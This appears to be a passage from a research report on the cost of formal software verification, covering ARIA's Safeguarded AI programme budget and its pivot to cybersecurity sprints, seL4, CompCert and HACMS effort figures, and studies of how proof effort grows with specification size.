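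His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now connect over the open internet instead of dedicated wires. He said he chose targets like this because the programme had to have an effect sooner if AI was going to change society sooner, and because feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical systems. Tools for checking software could also help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks.

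### The cyber-physical products are dropped

ARIA later cancelled the second phase of Applications, which was meant to produce deployable products for physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, the existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and a small number of exceptional teams might receive extensions. By then, one pilot team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled their processes.

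ARIA's stated reason was that the pace of AI progress had undermined an assumption behind the programme. The products were supposed to demonstrate a much less risky way of using powerful AI than giving everyone access to a general-purpose chatbot. That would have been most useful if developers had kept the riskiest systems off the open market. ARIA concluded that they would not, and that it could do more good by strengthening cyber defences.

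Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, then succeeded Dalrymple as its director, and he became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann attributes the move of the £18 million to faster-than-expected AI progress, and the turn towards societal resilience to the fading prospect of international consensus.

The two remaining areas are Tooling (TA1) and Applications (TA2, a label previously used for Machine Learning). Ammann kept the end date of late 2027 but redefined success. In the narrow sense, success now means producing "credible proof points" during the programme, namely applications that demonstrate AI-assisted formal methods on important systems and a toolkit that makes those demonstrations possible. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

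Ammann asks for benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year where Dalrymple spoke of billions, but this does not mean that the new thesis lowers the value threshold. Dalrymple's thesis also had hundreds of millions a year among its selection criteria, and the two figures are compatible, since a benefit of £200 million a year for 20 years, discounted at 3.5%, is worth about £2.8 billion today (own arithmetic).

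Ammann still aims for deployment but commits to it less firmly than Dalrymple originally did. She wants real users to be able to compare the funded systems with what they already have, and she hopes to reach cyber-physical systems as the tools mature. She also asks whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027. Teams funded through such a call would have at most a year before the programme ends.

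### Eight-week sprints

The new Applications area began with a cybersecurity call in May 2026, in which ARIA offered £20 million, well over twice the budget of the cancelled product phase. Three to six "Blue Teams" would receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. One independent "Red Team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. Projects could start on 1 September 2026 and would last 10 to 15 months, finishing by the end of November 2027.

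Each project consists of eight-week sprints. A Blue Team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. The Red Team, which can watch the development throughout, then attacks the component for a week to expose gaps in the specification or in the assumptions about the attacker. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the results and agrees with ARIA on its next target.

ARIA chose short cycles because it could not predict what AI would soon make possible. The 2025 schedule, by contrast, gave each part a delivery date up to two and a half years ahead. Under the short cycles, ARIA has not committed to verifying a system of any particular size by the end of 2027.

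The call sheds further light on the £150,000 conversion. ARIA expects a typical Blue Team to have two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 per sprint for computing, on average. A project that lasts the full 15 months has room for eight sprints. The following figures for such a project are own arithmetic:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | £2.5m | £3m | £3.5m |
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 |
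| Person-years over 15 months | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Award per person-year | £1m | £800,000 | £700,000 |
| Computing at the maximum average rate | £1.6m | £1.6m | £1.6m |
| Remainder per person-year | £360,000 | £370,000 | £380,000 |

At £150,000 per person-year, a £3 million award would pay for 20 person-years, but ARIA expects it to pay for about four. At the Blue Teams' middle rate, the entire £59 million would pay for about 74 person-years, compared with 390 at the assumed rate of £150,000. Computing accounts for much of the gap, but the remaining cost is still more than £300,000 per person-year. The teams may need expensive specialists, have other costs, or have more staff than the typical figures give.

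The staffing also shows that ARIA expects AI to do much of the work. A team of two to four supplies between 0.23 and 0.46 person-years of labour in the six weeks of building and verification. ARIA wants the team to use that labour and a large computing budget to produce a piece of production-grade software with proofs of its key security properties. These figures are planned rather than measured, but if the teams publish their hours and computing bills alongside what they proved, the sprints could provide some of the best cost data in the field.

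By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets ranged from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A team that began on 1 September would have finished its first sprint in late October.

Eight projects are more than ARIA planned for in the call. If all eight are Blue Teams receiving at least £2.5 million each, they use up the £20 million, leaving nothing for the Red Team. If one is the Red Team, the other seven can receive only slightly more than the minimum. Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertises public research funding, listed a further round that opened in September. In December, ARIA's funding page still listed the call as open to new Blue Teams, with the next dates to be confirmed. ARIA may therefore have made smaller awards than it advertised, or added money.

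The figures for the whole programme don't match its stated total either. The £18 million and the planned budget for tools come to about £40 million. The pilots and the first phase of Machine Learning bring the total to £46.5 million, and the cybersecurity call brings it to £66.5 million (own arithmetic). ARIA still describes the programme as backed by £59 million. Some planned awards may have shrunk, part of the £18 million may have gone into applications after all, or the headline figure may be out of date. Until ARIA publishes actual spending by area, the budgets in its calls are only a rough guide to what each part has cost.

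### Was ARIA too cautious about AI, or too ambitious about deployment?

ARIA's explanation is that it underestimated AI. In 2024 and 2025 it planned to spend almost a third of the programme's money on teaching frontier models to write world models and search for proofs. By November 2025, Dalrymple thought AI companies would soon provide much of this at their own expense. If he was right, part of the one-off cost of guaranteed-safe AI has moved from public funders to companies that would have paid it anyway. In that case, the £18 million is better spent on tools that any capable model can use.

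There is good evidence that AI improved quickly. Ammann refers to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI models complete half of the time. METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. But the interview with Dalrymple presents METR's results as a measure of ability in software research and development. Such progress is encouraging for work on code and proofs, where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence that AI can write a sound model of a power grid, where a mistake may go unnoticed until the model is tested against real data.

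The events also support a less favourable interpretation, that the first deployment kept slipping. The target went from a production deployment in early 2024 to a stretch goal that August, and then to products or pilots in 2025. All of this happened before the pivot, in which ARIA cancelled the phase meant to deliver the products and turned to verified software. ARIA had excluded verified software in 2024 because people already considered it possible and valuable. Ammann's answer is that the new challenge is scale. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software could resist determined attackers, but proofs remained too laborious for large systems.

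Faster AI progress only partly explains why ARIA dropped the physical products. Better AI should have made them easier to build, and a programme limited only by its models' ability could have brought the deadline forward. ARIA also had other reasons for changing its priorities, including the urgency of cyber defence and the loss of the international consensus that the products were meant to encourage. Dalrymple's remark about faster feedback in information technology also suggests that he expected physical applications to take longer than the programme allowed.

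ARIA cancelled the second phase before any team had begun it, so the cancellation is not evidence that the products would have failed. Nobody has tested whether £2 million to £4 million and about 18 months would be enough for a certified grid controller, even with the shared tools provided. The pivot is more informative about the cost of proofs and general-purpose AI (p and part of F in the formula), which ARIA now expects to fall without its help, than about the cost of world models and specifications (m and s).

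The comparison with cybersecurity makes the missing evidence matter more. A Blue Team will receive about as much as ARIA had planned to give a team building a physical product. For most of its targets, the Blue Team does not have to model an electricity network or supply chain, and it may deliver several components of increasing difficulty. If £3 million is a sensible budget for this work, the original allocation for a physical product looks low, unless Machine Learning would have contributed a great deal or the Blue Teams are spending heavily on computing to save time.

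Cancelling the grant also left the toolkit's long-term maintenance unsettled. The Machine Learning organisation was supposed to take over the Backend and Interface code in 2027, with its own long-term funding. Ammann now lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance among the programme's open questions. Anyone who relies on a certified system after 2027 will need somebody to maintain the proof checkers and libraries, which the £59 million was never meant to pay for indefinitely.

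### ARIA's neighbouring programme

ARIA also funds Scaling Trust, a programme on how AI agents belonging to different people or organisations can coordinate, negotiate and verify claims securely. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the programme has nearly £50 million and offers each team £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, with the possibility of renewal.

Only part of this £50 million programme overlaps with guaranteed-safe AI. In its call for proposals, ARIA seeks 4 to 6 teams to build open-source agents and components, and three research centres and another 4 to 12 teams for a separate track on fundamental research. The research track's tasks include turning security that has only been tested into "provable guarantees". That work could supply components for a guaranteed-safe system, such as a way for two companies to check each other's certificates without revealing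 confidential data. But the guarantees concern dealings between agents, and the programme does not aim to build a world model, a safety specification and a verifier for one deployed AI system. Adding its budget to the £59 million would therefore overstate what ARIA is spending on guaranteed-safe AI.

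## What past software verification projects cost

Unlike ARIA's figures, which show what a funder planned to spend, figures from finished software projects show what verification actually cost. The most useful of these projects is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that a team at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, built and verified between April 2005 and July 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) breaks the effort down by task. Other figures range from 8 to 25 person-years and from $127 to $700 per line of code, mostly because they cover different things and price a person-year differently.

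### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps the kernel as small as possible and leaves jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to an earlier paper on the same project, *seL4* by Klein, Andronick and colleagues.

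The team used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove functional correctness, in the sense that the C code never does anything its specification does not allow. They needed three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification describes what each operation does. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to pick any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready to run, or to idle.
- The executable specification describes how the kernel does it. The kernel searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. The team wrote this layer as a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it into Isabelle automatically.
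- The C code does the same job with pointers and linked lists, so that it runs fast.

Two refinement proofs connect these layers. For each proof, the team defined a relation between the states of the lower and upper layers. They then showed that whenever the lower layer takes a step from a pair of related states, the upper layer can take one that leaves the new states related too, so the lower layer can never do anything the upper layer could not. Together, the two proofs connect the C code to the abstract specification.

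Most of the labour went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold at all times. For example, an invariant might state that every backward link in a scheduling queue points to the right thread. The team had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves this invariant, including operations unrelated to scheduling, because a stray pointer anywhere could corrupt the queue. They proved about 80 invariants for the executable specification alone. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof, and showing that the two layers correspond took the rest.

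By 2009 the seL4 proof had reached about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains seL4, compares this with about 60,000 lines for the machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 can't overflow a buffer, follow a null pointer or get stuck in a call that never returns. The group counts 160 bugs in the C code, of which 16 were found through testing and early use and 144 through verification.

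The 2009 proof depended on substantial assumptions, namely that the C compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, that the kernel handled the processor's caches properly, and that 1,200 lines of start-up code worked. The proof covered the remaining 7,500 lines of C, in a version for one type of single-core ARM processor. The team later removed the need to assume the compiler was correct by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

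Functional correctness also does not imply security, which must first be defined separately. The team later proved that seL4 can stop one program from altering another's data or reading its secrets. But Klein and colleagues warn that their models do not represent time, so the confidentiality proof gives very little assurance about secrets that leak through the timing of operations. Even a proof about software therefore depends on a model, in this case of the processor and the C language.

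### Reconciling the figures for seL4

The 2014 paper reports 22.7 person-years for the kernel and its correctness proof. Design and code took 2.2 person-years, nearly all for the Haskell prototype, and the C version took only two months. The two specifications took 7 person-months. The first refinement proof took 8 person-years and the second took 3 person-years. The remaining 9 person-years went into proof tools, libraries and a formal model of the C language, all of which later projects can reuse.

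In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein gives 25 person-years for the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned. He attributes about 12 of these to verifying the kernel itself.

| Person-years | Cost per line of C | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | About $700 | Everything, including abandoned work | Klein |
| 22.7 | $362 | Design, code, tools and proof | Klein and colleagues |
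| 13.7 | $218 | Design, code and proof, without tools | Own arithmetic from the row above |
| About 12 | Under $350 | Verification of the kernel alone | Klein |
| 8 | $127 | Estimate for a similar new kernel, with existing tools | Klein and colleagues |

The fall from $700 to $362 per line mostly reflects a lower cost per person-year, since the labour in the two figures differs by only 9%. With 8,700 lines of C, $362 per line implies about $139,000 per person-year, and $700 implies about $244,000, or $210,000 if Klein divided by the 7,500 verified lines (own arithmetic). The sources don't explain what either rate includes.

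*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 group, cites the 2014 paper for a total of less than $400 per line, "not counting one-off investments into tools and proof libraries". The paper's figure of $362 includes those investments. Without tools, the same rate gives about $218. The quoted description better fits Klein's older figure of under $350, which excludes tools but assumes a higher cost per person-year.

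*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by staff of NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics, gives the $362 per line as the cost of the correctness proof, although that figure also includes designing and writing the kernel. The paper adds $78 per line for the security proofs and estimates that a similar project could by then cost around $200 per line. That is close to $205, the sum of the journal's $127 for a repeat and the $78 for the security proofs.

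According to a 2012 article, building software this way costs about 25 times as much as building it with no verification or testing. Toby (2015), a NICTA researcher writing on the project's mailing list, suspected that this figure came from comparing the 25 person-years with a guess of one person-year for a simple untested kernel. He recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source. Based on that paper's figures, the total cost was about ten times the cost of designing and coding seL4, or six times if the tools are left out (own arithmetic).

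The estimates for repeating the work are forecasts. Klein and colleagues expect that 6 person-years of proof and 2 of design and coding would be enough for a new kernel verified by the same method. Klein's own estimate is a little more cautious, at "10, maybe 8" person-years, assuming the same team. Trustworthy Systems estimates less than 10.

The figure of 22.7 person-years is approximate. The team calculated how much time each contributor spent on the security proofs each week, but they give what they call rough, conservative estimates for the kernel and its correctness proof. Careful counting lowered some of their earlier published figures for the security proofs, so the true total for the correctness proof may also be somewhat lower than estimated.

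In the cost formula for guaranteed-safe AI, seL4's tools count towards the one-off cost F (9 person-years), the proof towards p (11), the design and code towards c (2.2) and the specifications towards s (about 0.6). The figure for specifications is low partly because the designers could decide for themselves what the kernel should do. It also leaves out some specification work that was counted as proof, since the first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification.

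The security proofs took 4.1 person-years. The team saved effort by proving the properties for the short abstract specification, then using the already finished proof to carry them over to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

The lowest seL4 estimate is 8 person-years, more than the 2.5 to 5 person-years that one of ARIA's Blue Teams would have. However, a Blue Team has to prove only the main security properties of its software.

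### Comparisons with other kernels

Klein and colleagues conclude that verified software costs only about twice as much as software engineered to ordinary industry standards. They compare two estimates, 8 person-years to repeat the project and 4 person-years from SLOCCount, a program that predicts development cost from the number of lines of code.

A comparison between finished projects is less favourable to seL4. Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from the same family, took a team in Karlsruhe about 6 person-years. seL4 took 3.8 times as much effort if the work on its tools is counted, and 2.3 times as much if it isn't (own arithmetic). The Karlsruhe team had already built an earlier kernel, which may have saved them time, but their 6 person-years leave out later debugging, which seL4 largely avoids, according to the blog post.

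The seL4 team also compares its costs with those of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The scheme's highest assurance level is EAL7, and an industry rule of thumb is that the level below it, EAL6, costs $1,000 per line of code. That would be $8.7 million for 8,700 lines, compared with roughly $3.1 million for seL4 at the 2014 rate (own arithmetic for the second figure). EAL6 also gives weaker assurance than seL4's verification, because it requires only a semi-formal model of the design and an informal argument that the code matches it.

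The rule of thumb may have come from a single product. According to the blog post, Green Hills put the cost of its high-assurance microkernel at about $1,000 per line, including evaluation and certification. Klein concedes that comparing this with seL4's $362 is "not entirely fair", because the seL4 figure excludes certification and because the Common Criteria mostly address security rather than functional correctness. The team's original 2009 paper gave a figure of $10,000 per line, but this was a typing error, which they corrected in 2014.

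The comparison suggests that a machine-checked proof need not be the more expensive way to gain confidence in a small program that would have needed expensive certification anyway. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company would pay for a proof when its competitors sell uncertified software.

### Other verified software

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists the effort that the original papers reported for eight verified systems. Seven rows of the table below come from that list, the three seL4 rows from the 2014 paper, and the BilbyFs row from the blog post. Verisoft was a German project to verify everything from the hardware up to the applications. Cells are empty where these sources give no figure.

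| Project | Size | Property proved | Person-years | Elapsed time | Tools included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 of proof | Functional correctness | 22.7, with design and code | 4 years 3 months | Yes, 9 person-years |
| seL4 security | | Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 | 21 months for confidentiality | |
| seL4 binary | | Compiled kernel matches the C code | 2 | 20 months | |
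| CompCert C compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | Compiled program behaves as its source code does | 3 | | |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | | Under 5 | | |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | | 1 | | |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 lines of code, 10,000 of proof | | Under 2 | | |
| Nucleus garbage collector | 6,000 lines of code and proof | | 0.75 | | |
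| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | | 0.5 | | |
| SHA-256 and HMAC cryptography | 407 lines of code, 14,400 of proof | | | | |
| BilbyFs file system, two operations | 500 lines of code, 7,500 of proof | Functional correctness | 0.3 (own arithmetic) | | |
| Verisoft | About 245,000 proof steps | Functional correctness of a whole stack, partly unfinished | | | |

The seL4 row here differs from the one in Fisher and colleagues' table, which pairs 13 person-years, excluding the tools, with 480,000 lines of proof. The proof had about 200,000 lines when the team completed those 13 person-years of work. The 480,000 figure is from around 2014 and includes the security proofs and other additions. A better match for it is about 31 person-years, the total for the tasks that the 2014 paper lists (own arithmetic). Dividing 480,000 by 13 overstates the team's speed by more than a factor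 of two.

Estimates of effort per line of code are even less reliable. CertiKOS took half a person-year per thousand lines of code, while RockSalt may have taken as many as 20 person-years per thousand, because its 100 lines of code needed 10,000 lines of proof. Neither rate is a sound basis for estimating the effort a 10,000-line program would take.

CompCert is the best comparison for seL4, since both are in practical use and the other systems on Fisher and colleagues' list are research prototypes. CompCert translates C programs into machine code, and its main theorem guarantees that the translation preserves a program's behaviour. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert was so much cheaper than seL4. Its developers could state correctness concisely, whereas a kernel needs a long specification of everything it does. CompCert also works in more than ten separate passes, each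 of which can have its own proof, while nearly every part of a microkernel depends on the others.

The effort spent on CompCert increased as the compiler grew. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, reports 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. By 2018 the totals were about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to lecture slides in the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. A table that gives only the first 3 person-years therefore describes an early version of the compiler.

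CompCert also shows how much it matters which parts of a system a proof covers. The computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that nobody had verified at the time and in the model of the hardware. His team then used about six years of processor time to look for cases where CompCert produced wrong code, and found none.

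The prototypes that took less work tend to be less polished. CertiKOS ran up to twice as slowly on most of its tests, and Quark took 24% longer than an ordinary browser engine to load a set of websites. seL4 needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. The main shortcut that made seL4's messages this fast took the team another 5 person-months to verify.

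BilbyFs's developers tried to reduce the work of verification by writing it in Cogent, a language that compiles to C and automatically produces a proof that the C is correct. People then have to verify only the simpler Cogent program. The blog post reports 0.6 person-years per thousand lines for two operations, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The seL4 figure matches the 12 person-years that exclude tools, so a full comparison would also have to count the work of building Cogent. The sample is small, and the post cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

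Large companies have mostly chosen methods that prove less. Engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted model checking, an automatic search through the possible states of a design, because testing missed subtle errors in their distributed systems. Facebook built INFER, which looks only for null pointer errors and resource leaks. It checks a programmer's change in under ten minutes and Facebook's whole Android and iOS code base in four hours. Checks like these cover millions of lines at a tiny cost per line, but that figure can't be used to estimate the cost of proving functional correctness.

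### HACMS: verified software in a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote attack. seL4 and CompCert already existed, and Fisher and colleagues call this crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the work. The programme lasted four and a half years, in three 18-month phases. Its Air Team developed its methods on a small commercial quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

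A Red Team of professional penetration testers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration, they made the quadcopter stop responding to its operator in mid-flight, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The Air Team replaced the quadcopter's processor and rewrote much of its software, including the flight control and the code that talks to the ground station. They used Ivory, a new programming language whose compiler produces C code free of memory errors. After 16 months they had about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code, though the quadcopter could still do only about 80% of its original satellite-guided route following. They proved three things:

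- The software is memory safe, which rules out a large class of attacks.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks proper authentication.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motor controller.

This is far short of full functional correctness, which explains how the Air Team could cover nine times as much code as seL4 contains in less than half the time. The language enforced memory safety, so nobody had to prove it by hand for each function. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that need physical access. The third property does not rule out jamming, which can stop messages from arriving.

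The Red Team then had another six weeks with full access to the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

In the second phase, the Air Team deliberately added unverified software, a camera application running on Linux, to the same computer as the critical code and used seL4 to keep the two apart. Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way. This time the Red Team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls. The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

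In the third phase, Boeing's helicopter received new software for the outer loops of its control laws, which steer the helicopter rather than keep it steady. It also received a verified geofence, which overrides other commands if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. In a final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave that area.

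The geofence resembles the monitor and backup controller that proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want to place around an AI system. The HACMS developers proved that its software was functionally correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. The proofs cover programs, not the weather or a helicopter's aerodynamics, so HACMS does not measure what a world model would cost.

HACMS shows that a small verified core can provide a great deal of protection. The designers left Linux, the camera application and other older software unverified and needed only to confine them. This approach keeps p low as long as all dangerous actions pass through the core. The Red Team's failure is good evidence that the vehicles became more secure, because a team with the same amount of time had easily broken into the originals. It doesn't show that a better-funded attacker would also fail, and the test didn't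 cover attacks outside its rules.

### Selection effects

The projects in the table are unrepresentative of software in general, mostly in ways that make verification look cheaper than it would be elsewhere.

Past software verification projects have all been small. Fisher and colleagues put the limit for interactive proof assistants at roughly 100,000 lines of code. Klein considered it infeasible to verify the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines. Multiplying $362 per line by a larger line count could underestimate the cost, because proof effort may grow faster than program size.

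Developers also designed the software to make verification easier. The seL4 team wrote a new kernel instead of verifying an existing one. They limited it to a single processor core and kept interrupts switched off during most kernel operations, so that they had almost no concurrency to reason about. They moved device drivers and decisions about memory use out of the kernel, and avoided several common features of C, such as calling functions through pointers. When a proof became awkward, they could ask the kernel's designers to change the code. About half of the roughly 500 changes during the first refinement fixed bugs, and the rest were meant to make the proof easier. Klein and colleagues call this freedom to change the code essential to finishing in the time available.

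The first lesson Fisher and colleagues draw from the projects they reviewed is therefore *Don't verify existing code*. Someone who verifies an old program has to work out from its code and documentation what it was supposed to do. An electricity company with 20 years of control software would face this problem, and the table gives no cost for it.

The teams were also unusually skilled. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were experts in formal methods. seL4's builders included specialists in both operating systems and proof, and they extended the proof tools themselves when needed. A team without that experience would need training and would get less done per person-year.

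Finally, a project needs to finish before it can report what a complete proof cost. Klein and colleagues describe several that did not:

- UCLA Secure Unix, in the 1970s, completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its implementation proofs, after 5 person-years.
- The Provably Secure Operating System, from the same period, never completed any substantial proof about its code.
- VFiasco and its successor Robin produced a precise model of much of the C++ language but did not verify substantial parts of a kernel.
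- Verisoft XT set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, and eventually switched to a small idealised version.

A funder pays for failed projects as well as successful ones. If a share q of projects succeed, each success takes C person-years and each failure takes K person-years before it stops, the average effort per success is C + K(1 − q)/q person-years. Suppose one project in three succeeds, a success takes 23 person-years and a failure takes 5, as UCLA's did. The funder then pays for 33 person-years per verified system. If each failure takes 15 person-years, this rises to 53. The success rate is invented, because nobody has a full list of the attempts.

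Other biases make seL4's cost overstate the cost of later projects. seL4 was a research project whose team had to invent many of its methods, and later teams can start with better tools. Klein also expects ordinary applications to be easier to verify than a microkernel, because their parts depend less on one another. A skilled team could therefore probably verify a small, carefully designed program now for less than the seL4 team spent, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a large existing system that its owners can't redesign.

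## How proof effort grows with size, and how well it can be predicted

seL4's cost per line would be enough to price a larger system only if verification effort grew in proportion to the size of the software. The seL4 group used its own records to find out whether it does. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, bring together three of the group's studies, which suggest that effort grows with roughly the square of the size of the specification. They describe this as a pattern in finished proofs, and say that a model for predicting new ones is still an open question.

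### Three studies of finished proofs

Software managers sometimes estimate a program's size by counting function points, which measure what the program does for its users. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) tested this method on the seL4 kernel. For each function the kernel offers to other programs, they counted function points from the user manual under COSMIC, an international standard, and the lines of specification and C code involved in that function. The published significance levels imply a sample of about 30 functions (own arithmetic).

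Function points predicted size poorly. Their correlation with size was 0.19 for the C code, 0.15 for the executable specification and 0.31 for the abstract specification, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and none of these was statistically significant. The sizes of the code and the two specifications correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.89 to 0.95. Function points did poorly partly because a complicated routine for deleting objects adds a lot of code but few function points to the functions that call it. Removing this routine and one other outlier raised the correlation with the abstract specification only to 0.37. The researchers were counting COSMIC function points for the first time and studied only one system, so function points might predict size better elsewhere.

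Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, compared effort with lines of proof script in nine projects connected with seL4: six proofs and three specifications. A straight line accounted for 91% of the variation in person-weeks (R² = 0.914). For 24 individual contributions, they compared the total number of lines changed with the time each person reported spending. A straight line fitted these about as well (R² = 0.93), but with a very different slope. People rewrite many lines before finishing a proof, so a figure for effort per line is of little use unless readers know whether it counts the lines in the finished work or every line changed.

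The seL4 project's rule of thumb, which Shankar quotes in *Formal Methods at Scale*, is three to four weeks of work per 1,000 lines of proof. However, nobody knows how long a proof will be until it is finished. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for something a manager could measure earlier. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (smaller results from which a proof is built) in six Isabelle projects with more than 215,000 lines of proof in total. Four of the projects were from seL4.

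In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, Matichuk (2018) defines the size of a statement as the number of distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those definitions use. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to prove the statement, including every lemma it relies on from the same project. In all six projects, proof size grew with roughly the square of statement size, but the strength of the relation varied widely, with R² between 0.15 and 0.85.

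The weakest fit came from seL4's confidentiality proof, where many lemmas mention large definitions that their proofs never use. When Matichuk left out these unused definitions, R² rose to between 0.69 and 0.94. But this measure requires the finished proof, so a manager can't use it to forecast effort. The 15,018 lemmas are also far from independent observations, because lemmas in one project share many of the same supporting lines.

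### Doubling the statement

Matichuk publishes the fitted curve for each project. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, it is

lines of proof = 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4

where x is the size of the statement without unused definitions. A statement of size 400 needs about 5,300 lines of proof, and one of size 800 needs about 24,300. At three to four weeks per 1,000 lines, doubling the statement raises the work from 16–21 person-weeks to 73–97. If effort were proportional to statement size, the larger proof would take only 32–42. The table gives the results of the same calculation for all four seL4 proofs (own arithmetic from Matichuk's curves).

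| seL4 proof | Lines at size 400 | Lines at size 800 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants of the abstract specification | 5,300 | 24,300 | 4.6 times |
| Refinement to the executable specification | 3,700 | 13,000 | 3.5 times |
| Integrity | 660 | 3,200 | 4.9 times |
| Confidentiality | 60 | 2,400 | 38 times |

A pure square law would give a growth factor of 4. The factor of 38 mostly reflects the curve's poor fit at small sizes. The variation in the size 800 column is a bigger problem for forecasting, because statements of equal size in the same kernel need anywhere from 2,400 to 24,300 lines.

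Matichuk's explanation for the quadratic growth is that every operation in a kernel has to preserve every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants there are 100 things to prove, and with 20 of each there are 400. Some of seL4's developers had already guessed that their total effort was quadratic in the kernel's size.

The relation is less reliable outside software. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette and colleagues, including Matichuk, repeated the analysis on an online library of 215 Isabelle developments. About 50 developments had an R² above 0.7, and about 50 more had one between 0.5 and 0.7. The rest fitted worse or had too few lemmas to analyse. The best fits were mostly in software verification, but even among these the coefficient of x² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, a factor of about 300. They conclude that statement size alone cannot predict proof size.

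For some statements, no formula of this kind could work either. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and took more than 350 years to prove, and Matichuk points out that a programmer could write a short program whose correctness depends on it. Conversely, a program with 100,000 lines of complicated code would be trivial to verify if it always returned before running any of them. He expects most real software to avoid both extremes, because people have to understand it well enough to believe it works.

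Klein and colleagues also note that the three studies linking specification to effort measured different things, and that nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a whole specification. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists other open questions, including how much rework each newly discovered invariant causes and how long a project already under way will take to finish.

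### Splitting a system into parts

If cost grows with the square of size, splitting a system into parts should make verification cheaper. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, sets out the arithmetic in a blog post (Heiser (2025), *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*). Suppose that a system with a specification of size S costs aS² to verify. If its designers divide it into k equal and independent parts, the total cost is

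k × a(S/k)² = aS²/k

Proof effort then grows linearly with system size if the size of the parts stays constant. A system of size S has S/s parts of size s, which together take a × s × S effort, so a system twice as large takes twice the effort.

Heiser calls this argument vastly oversimplified. The specifications of the parts will together be larger than the specification of the whole, because each one must also describe what its part requires from the other parts. Somebody also has to prove that the parts together satisfy the overall specification.

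The extra description that interfaces require can cancel the saving from splitting a system into parts. Taking only the squared term of the curve above, a system of size 800 needs about 27,700 lines of proof as a single piece and 6,900 as four independent parts. If the interfaces make each part's specification 25% larger, the total is 10,800 lines, plus the proof that the parts fit together. If they double each specification, the total is back at 27,700, plus that same proof. In general, splitting into k parts saves nothing once each part's specification has grown by a factor of √k (own arithmetic).

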